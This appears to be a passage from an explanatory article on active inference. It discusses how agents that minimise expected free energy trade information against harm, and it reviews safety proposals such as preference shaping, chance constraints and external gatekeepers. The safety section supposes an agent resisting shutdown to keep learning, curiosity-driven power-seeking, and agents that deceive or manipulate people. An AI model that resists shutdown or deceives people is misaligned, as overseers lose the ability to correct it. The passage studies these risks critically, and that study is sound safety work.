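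The researchers fitted each person's choices with an active inference model and two reinforcement learning models, one with a model of the task and one without. Active inference scored best on the Bayesian information criterion, which combines how closely a model fits with a penalty for extra parameters. They also report that activity at the front of the brain tracked expected free energy, and that partly overlapping regions tracked the two kinds of uncertainty. *eLife*, which published the study, rated the evidence as solid.

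The high rate of asking does not by itself show that players value information for its own sake, because a player who wanted only apples should also ask every time. The risky path yields 9.6 apples on average in a generous round and 2.4 in a mean one. A player who knows this and doesn't ask can expect six apples from either path. A player who asks can take the risky path in generous rounds and the safe one in mean rounds, and expects 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after paying the ranger. If the ranger charged 2.5 apples, only a player who valued the answer for itself would pay.

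The model comparison has a similar weakness. The active inference model had separate free coefficients for the terms of G, so that one person could care more about reducing novelty and another about reducing variability. The reinforcement learning models had no weight on information. Their free parameters were a learning rate, a temperature that sets how random choices are, and in one model a prior. The result is therefore evidence that a model in which information has some value fits people better than those two alternatives, but it doesn't support the founders' weighting, because the winning model's coefficients could differ from that weighting. Testing the weighting would require comparing a version with free coefficients to one that fixes them all at one.

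The brain recordings can't settle the matter either. If activity in a region rises and falls with novelty, the correlation is the same whether the person gives novelty a large or small weight.

### How many choices are left

Varying T is a better way to tell the theories apart. An experimenter can give people the same knowledge about two options but tell some that they have one choice left and others that they have six.

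The lamp shows what each theory implies. Suppose the experimenter adds a payment to the first pull of the lever and raises it until the person stops reading the lamp. This reveals the most reward, in total, that the person will give up for one reading:

- A person who wants only reward gives up as much as 0.2(T − 1).
- A person who uses the one-step G, with curiosity coefficient β, gives up 0.693β/c at every T.
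- A person who plans ahead and also values information for itself gives up the sum of the two, 0.2(T − 1) + 0.693β/c.

If willingness to pay rises with T, the person is planning to use the information. If the person still pays when T is 1, they are paying for information that has no use within the task. Schwartenbeck and colleagues concede that experiments have found information becomes more valuable when there is more time left to use it. This counts against the one-step score but not against the recursive version of G, which also predicts a rise.

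If people gave up reward for information at T = 1, the result would be harder to interpret. It could come from an information term like the one in G, or from habit. Outside the laboratory, people can nearly always use what they learn in a later choice, so a person who has learned that information tends to lead to reward might seek it even when told that this choice is the last. Such a habit would be a bonus learned from experience of reward, and its size would depend on the circumstances in which it formed.

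### People who want apples more

Suppose an experiment did find that people would give up rewards for a reading at T = 1, with one person giving up 1.386 and another 0.347. The second person may be a quarter as curious, if both have a c of 0.5, or may want the reward four times as much, if both have a β of 1. Since β and the preference scale are interchangeable, the choices fit either description equally well. People do differ in how much they want apples, or the money that apples bring, so the founders would expect a wide spread of fitted weights if everybody valued a nat of information at a nat of preference. The critics would expect the same spread if people differed in curiosity.

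Another measure of how much each person wants apples would help only if it gave a value in nats. For example, a person's willingness to work for an apple measures how much they want apples relative to avoiding effort, so it does not determine c.

An experimenter could instead test whether the ratio β/c stays the same when the rewards are unchanged. If a person's fitted ratio in the forest game also predicted how much they would give up for information in a different game with the same apples, it would at least be a stable trait. If the ratio changed with the number of rounds or the usefulness of the information, the weight would look more like a summary of planning than a preference.

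Fitting the coefficients separately does allow one stricter test. G gives the same weight to a nat of information about a hidden state as to a nat about a parameter, and changing c cannot alter that ratio. If people consistently gave up twice as much reward per nat to learn today's context as to learn how the path usually behaves, the standard formula would be wrong about them, however much they liked apples. Counting the nats is difficult because someone who starts with no idea of a path's odds learns far more from one visit than someone with firm expectations, so the researcher has to know how confident each player was before the first round.

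## What each answer means for safety

In the forest game, someone who overvalues information loses a few apples. A machine that chooses by minimising expected free energy (G) might cause damage or injury to get information, so its designers need to know how much it will give up to learn. Several advocates of active inference expect such machines to be safer than agents that only maximise reward. Incidents with other AI systems, such as ordinary language-model agents, are not evidence for or against their claims, which are only about machines that choose by minimising G.

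### What the advocates claim

Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, expects active inference to make an agent both cautious and curious. Wen argues that an agent that minimises surprise has a "natural" risk aversion because it tries to keep its model of the world stable and predictable, and that its curiosity is principled because it explores for expected information and not for novelty alone. Wen proposes a hierarchy of agents in which language models write out beliefs and preferences in plain words that people can read and correct, and expects the drive to minimise surprise to make the agents accept correction.

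The proposal is conceptual, and Wen calls its predictions hypothetical. The suggested test uses abstract puzzles and adds measures of safety, such as how well an agent responds to human feedback mid-task.

Caution and curiosity can also conflict. A robot that hears an unfamiliar noise from a machine can back away or open the cover to look. Wen counts both avoiding surprise and seeking information as benefits, but which action the robot takes depends on the balance between them.

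Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, trace caution to the risk term in G. Risk becomes very large when a policy leads to outcomes that have almost no probability under the preference distribution, so the agent avoids such policies. The ambiguity term gives the agent a reason to find out more before acting, for example by asking clarifying questions when a user's request is unclear.

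They also define harm to a person as how surprising events are under that person's own model of the world, which includes the person's preferences. From this they sketch a version of Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Their robot prefers less harm to more, seeks clear information about how much harm a person is suffering, and has no other goals. They describe the sketch as an illustration because a working version would need agents that can learn other agents' models of the world, and nobody has built such agents yet.

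In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa and colleagues call the theory "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making" and mention robot-assisted surgery as an application. Their evidence for risk aversion is the maze with the $1,000 arms, but the safe and reckless moves in that maze have the same G. None of the three works shows, by proof or measurement, that an agent minimising G does less harm than another kind of agent.

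### What the risk term avoids

Risk equals the expected surprise of the forecast outcomes under the preferences, minus the entropy of the forecast. The expected surprise works like an expected loss: a policy's 1 per cent chance of an outcome with a log preference 100 nats below neutral adds 1 nat to the expected surprise.

The entropy makes the agent less cautious. Suppose the agent can choose between a certain neutral outcome and an even gamble between outcomes 1 nat better and 1 nat worse. The average preference is the same, but the gamble's risk term is 0.693 nats lower because its outcome is more varied. If the gamble is pure chance, the ambiguity term adds the 0.693 nats back, and the agent is indifferent. If the result would reveal something hidden, the ambiguity is zero and the agent prefers the gamble. A risk-averse person would take the neutral outcome in both cases.

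A designer can still make the agent cautious through the shape of its preferences. If the preferences are a normal distribution around a target, with a variance of 1, the penalty in nats is half the squared distance from the target. Always being 2 units away then gives a penalty of 2 nats, while being 1 unit away half the time and 3 units away the other half gives an average penalty of 2.5 nats. But an agent that maximised a reward with the same squared penalty would be just as cautious, so this caution doesn't come from G.

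The First Law sketch depends on preferences in the same way. Da Costa and colleagues suggest a preference that falls exponentially with harm, so each nat of harm to the person lowers the log of that preference by a fixed number of nats. Asimov's law forbids harming a person, but under this preference the robot would cause some harm to get better information. Suppose the fixed number is one, and the robot can choose between an action that shows clearly how the person is and one whose signal is no better than a coin flip. If the two actions leave its forecast of the harm equally uncertain, the robot would cause up to 0.693 nats of extra expected harm to get the clear signal. If the fixed number is ten, it would cause up to 0.069.

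Da Costa and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent with a good model of people can use it to manipulate or deceive them, and that even a benevolent agent might deceive someone for that person's own good or disobey an explicit order. They suggest limiting what such agents can do until the agents understand people well enough.

### No finite aversion is a prohibition

Suppose an agent considers 1,000 hypotheses equally likely, and one experiment would reveal which is true. The information gain is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, but the experiment has a small chance of causing serious harm. The alternative is to do nothing, which is neutral and teaches the agent nothing. With a curiosity coefficient of β, the agent prefers to experiment when 6.9β exceeds the chance of harm multiplied by the strength of its aversion to that harm.

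| Chance of harm | Aversion (nats below neutral) | Expected cost (nats) | β | Weighted information (nats) | Preferred choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 1 | 6.9 | Experiment |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 6.9 | Do nothing |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 | 1 | 6.9 | Experiment |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1.5 | 10.4 | Experiment |

An agent with an aversion of 100 nats to a harm still accepts a 1 per cent chance of it, even though its preference distribution makes the harm about 10⁴³ times less probable than a neutral outcome. At 1,000 nats it refuses that chance but accepts anything below 0.69 per cent. If the agent keeps finding new questions and runs an experiment with a 0.6 per cent risk of disaster for each, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 experiments is 45 per cent.

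Ordinary ways of expressing preferences produce much weaker aversions. Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, suggest setting the preference scale by asking people how much more desirable the best outcome is than the worst. If someone says a neutral outcome is 1,000 times as desirable as the harm, the aversion is only 6.9 nats. The agent would then be indifferent between doing nothing and running an experiment certain to cause the harm.

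The agent may run the experiment even when doing nothing scores better. In the second row of the table, doing nothing leads by 3.1 nats. With a policy precision of 1, the agent would still run the experiment 4.3 per cent of the time, but with a precision of 8 it would almost never run it.

Any agent that weighs expected harms against benefits accepts some small risks. An agent that maximises expected reward takes risks to gain information only if it expects to use what it learns, whereas an agent that minimises G may take risks to gain information it will never use.

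### Curiosity and instrumental convergence

Some things, such as resources and continued operation, are useful for almost any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012, a wide range of intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives an example from Atari video games, where avoiding death helps an agent finish the game and satisfy its curiosity.

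In *Free Energy Principle*, an AI Alignment Forum entry last updated in December 2022, Leventov and plex report the argument that active inference handles exploration and exploitation in a principled way. But Leventov has also read the theory as a formalisation of instrumental convergence, which is less reassuring. Leventov equates instrumental convergence with minimising expected free energy (G), because an agent can keep improving G by planning further ahead, planning more accurately and carrying out its plans more reliably, even though G has no finite value when added up over an unlimited future.

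The equation is too strong, because much depends on the agent's preferences and how far ahead it plans. An agent that has a lever and a lamp but only one step left has no use for more resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a similar step in the general argument, from the premise that something would help with many goals to the conclusion that agents are likely to pursue it. Reading the lamp would help any agent that wants what is in the boxes, but a reward maximiser with three steps left should pull the lever instead.

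However, the step is easier to defend for information. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) counts acquiring information as a convergent instrumental goal and relates this to Good's theorem, under which free information never has negative value for an agent maximising expected utility. G also rewards information directly, so an agent that minimises G has a reason to seek information even when it serves no other goal.

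Valuing information could give the agent a reason to resist being switched off. Suppose it has 100 steps left, expects to gain 0.1 nats of information at each, and treats being switched off as neutral. It would lose 10 nats of expected information if it were switched off, so it would resist if it could, unless it preferred obeying to resisting by more than 10 nats. This reason weakens as the agent runs out of things to learn, but in a changing world it might never disappear.

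In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), Hayashi and Takahashi argue that curiosity can lead to power-seeking in AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general agent, and in a related agent called Self-AIXI. They describe these agents as planning by minimising expected free energy, and argue that the agents seek situations with many options out of curiosity as well as for future reward. Both agents are idealised, so the argument doesn't show how strong the tendency would be in a robot with limited computing power.

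Wen also expects instrumental convergence, with agents managing resources, building reputations and preserving themselves. As safeguards, Wen proposes that agents must state such aims in plain language as extensions of the preferences people gave them, and that people can audit how the agents used resources. Wen concedes that language may not make an agent's workings as transparent as the proposal assumes.

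### If theory fixes the balance

If the founders are right, β is always 1, and a designer can change how much an agent explores only by changing the agent's preferences or its model of the world. In a 2026 paper on assessing agency in AI systems, Friston and colleagues write that when an active inference agent behaves unexpectedly, the fault lies in its beliefs, preferences or assumptions, not in its decision rule.

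An engineer can make a robot more willing to ask questions by changing its preferences. Suppose a robot clearing a room is 90 per cent sure that its owner wants some old papers thrown away. Asking would settle the matter and provide 0.325 nats of information, but the robot has a preference of 0.5 nats against interrupting its owner. If it scores actions one step at a time, it won't ask, because the information is worth less than avoiding the interruption. If the engineer reduces that preference to 0.3 nats, the robot will ask, without becoming more willing to cause harm.

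The drawback is that changes made for other reasons also affect exploration. If the engineer doubles every preference to make the robot work harder, the robot also becomes less willing to ask questions.

A change to the model can remove curiosity. Engineers often use linear-Gaussian models, in which states change linearly and all noise is normally distributed with a fixed variance. A measurement then reduces uncertainty by the same amount whatever it shows and wherever the agent goes. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) credits Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries with showing that in such models the information term is the same for every policy and can't affect which one the agent chooses. The term is still in the formula, so a designer may not notice that the agent has no curiosity.

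The paper's remedy is to let the observation noise depend on the state, so that some places offer clearer observations than others. In one of its maze tests with this change, the information term favoured visiting a cue away from the direct route by 1.72 nats, but the preference term favoured staying away by 4.49. On those figures, the preferences would have to be about 2.6 times weaker before the agent would visit the cue. A working information term in the objective therefore does not guarantee that an agent will check before it acts.

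### If a designer sets the number

An explicit β is easier to control. A designer can record it, cap it, and run the same agent at several settings to see when it starts taking unacceptable risks. Safety then depends on choosing the right setting, which may differ from one purpose to another.

If β is too low, the agent may never correct a false belief about what people want. The robot with the papers asks its owner only if β is above 1.54. But the agent in the illustration accepts a 1 per cent chance of an outcome 1,000 nats below neutral once β exceeds 1.45, so any value high enough to make the robot ask also makes that agent take the risk. Raising a single coefficient makes harmless questions and dangerous experiments more attractive in the same proportion. It is safer to reduce the penalty for asking than to raise the value of all information.

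Curiosity also helps least when an agent is confidently wrong. The agent calculates information gain from its own beliefs, so if the robot is 99 per cent sure that the papers are rubbish, it expects to gain only 0.056 nats from an answer. It would then ask only if β were above 8.9. If it is completely sure, no value of β will make it ask.

A robot that plans ahead can have another reason to ask. Suppose wrongly throwing away the papers is 20 nats worse than neutral. At 90 per cent confidence, asking avoids an expected loss of 2 nats, more than the 0.5-nat penalty for interrupting, so the robot asks even if β is zero. At 99 per cent, asking avoids a loss of only 0.2 nats, so the robot doesn't ask. Good calibration, meaning that the robot is right about as often as it expects to be, is therefore more important here than a high β.

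The sufficient curiosity condition sets a minimum for β but not a safe maximum. The guarantees in *Curiosity is Knowledge* concern learning and regret, so they cover harm only if the designer has counted it as regret.

A designer can calculate a limit for a particular risk. An observation with N possible results provides at most ln N nats, so to make information alone insufficient to justify any chance of harm of p or more, the aversion must exceed

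β ln N / p.

If β is capped at 2, there are 1,000 possible results and p is 0.1 per cent, the aversion must be above about 13,800 nats. This calculation leaves out any reward the agent might get from the risky action. An aversion set this way also offers no protection against risks less likely than p, or against risks that the agent underestimates.

### If the agent adjusts the number

If an agent adjusts its own curiosity, testing it at its initial setting does not cover the settings it may reach later. Suppose β follows the rule 1 + κH, where H is the agent's uncertainty in nats and κ is 1. In the illustration H is 6.9, so β is 7.9 and the information counts for 54.6 nats. To get that information, the agent would accept a 1 per cent chance of an outcome almost 5,500 nats below neutral. The rule makes the agent most willing to take risks when it is most uncertain, which is also when it is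 least able to judge them.

A maximum for β would prevent this, but only if the update rule cannot change the maximum. Other quantities need limits too. If uncertainty lowers the policy precision to 0.5, the agent runs the experiment in the second row of the table 18 per cent of the time instead of 4.3 per cent, even though β is still 1. An agent that switches between value profiles may also mistake a dangerous context for a safe one and adopt the wrong profile.

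Learned preferences are a particular problem because experience of harm can weaken an agent's aversion to it. If an agent prefers outcomes in proportion to how often they have occurred, a harm that has occurred once, against a billion neutral outcomes, is only 20.7 nats below neutral. A 1 per cent chance of that harm then counts against an action by about 0.2 nats. After ten more such harms, the aversion falls to 18.3 nats, because harm is now more common in the agent's experience. Da Costa and colleagues allow their robot's preferences about harm to change with experience. For safety, the designer would have to exclude the aversion to harm from that learning, or at least set a minimum for it.

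### Limits that information cannot buy

A designer might try to prohibit an outcome by giving it a preferred probability of zero. Any policy that could lead to that outcome then has infinite G. Outside simple simulations, every policy normally has some chance of leading to it, so they all have infinite G and the agent can't choose between them.

Another approach is to rule out policies before the agent compares their scores. For example, the agent could consider only policies that it forecasts have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of causing serious harm. It then can't run the 1 per cent experiment, however high β is and however much it would learn. The limit still depends on accurate forecasts. It may also stop the agent from trying harmless actions that it wrongly considers dangerous, so the agent needs a safe way to learn about harm, such as a simulator or a person to ask.

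A version of this already exists as a chance constraint, a rule that the probability of leaving a safe region must not exceed a chosen level. *Chance-Constrained Active Inference* (van de Laar, Şenöz and colleagues, 2021) derives how an agent's beliefs should change under such a rule. If the agent forecasts a 90 per cent chance of staying safe and the rule requires 99 per cent, it multiplies the probability of every safe state by 1.1 and of every unsafe state by 0.1, then looks for an action that would bring about the corrected forecast.

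One test of the method compared two agents controlling a simulated drone in a gusty wind. The constrained agent had to keep the chance of the drone being below a minimum height to at most 1 per cent at each step. The other agent had an ordinary preference distribution centred above the minimum, with about 1 per cent of its probability below it. In 10,000 runs of each, which included a strong downdraught, the constrained agent mostly kept violations below 1 per cent, while the other agent systematically exceeded that level. The agent with ordinary preferences also pushed the drone down when it was above its preferred height, whereas the constrained agent did not.

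A preference distribution that gives an outcome a probability of 1 per cent doesn't limit that outcome to 1 per cent of the time. Even a 1 per cent chance of a violation at each step means a 63 per cent chance of at least one in 100 steps, if violations are independent. In the drone test, violations lasted longer when the researchers added a strong penalty on control effort. The drone knew its exact height and the statistics of the wind, and its objective did not reward information, so the test doesn't show how the constraint works in a curious agent.

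### A gatekeeper for cars

Walters and colleagues put the limit outside the agent. A gatekeeper simulates where the agent's present behaviour would lead, scores the results under people's preferences and intervenes if the risk is too high. The agent doesn't know these preferences, which should make it harder to exploit mistakes in them.

The researchers tried this on a simulated motorway with 24 cars. Half were background traffic, and the other 12 drove aggressively unless a gatekeeper switched them to a defensive style. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, ten steps ahead, and averaged its risk estimate with those of nearby gatekeepers. It switched its car to defensive driving when the average rose above 2.2 and back when it fell below 1.8. The researchers ran each arrangement 1,200 times for up to 80 steps:

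- With gatekeepers in four of the 12 cars, there were slightly fewer crashes than when all 12 always drove aggressively.
- With gatekeepers in all 12, there were about as few crashes in the first half of a run as when all 12 always drove defensively, but more in the second half.
- Around step 25, the 12 cars with gatekeepers had a clearly lower loss, a measure that combined speed, collisions and defensive driving, than cars that kept to either style.

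For most of a run, between 10 and 40 per cent of the cars were driving defensively, so traffic with gatekeepers kept much of the speed of aggressive driving. Collisions still occurred, as they did when every car always drove defensively.

The study supports forecasting and intervention, but it did not test the balance between exploration and exploitation. The cars followed fixed driving rules and did not minimise G. The gatekeepers could observe everything relevant, so the researchers dropped the information terms from the risk score, leaving ordinary discounted expected loss. The researchers chose the threshold of 2 by judgement, and it would have to change if the units of loss changed.

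The choice of score would matter more in a world the gatekeeper could not fully observe. The full risk score either subtracts information gain, as G does, or adds it, as the free energy of the future does when its likelihood term is held fixed. Walters and colleagues recommend adding it for safety-critical uses, where exploration is unwelcome. Suppose a gatekeeper blocks any action that scores above 5, and the agent wants to run the experiment with an expected cost of 10 nats and an information gain of 6.9. The gatekeeper blocks the experiment if the score is expected cost alone or if it adds the information gain. If the score subtracts the information gain, it comes to 3.1, and the gatekeeper allows the trade of harm for knowledge that it was meant to prevent.
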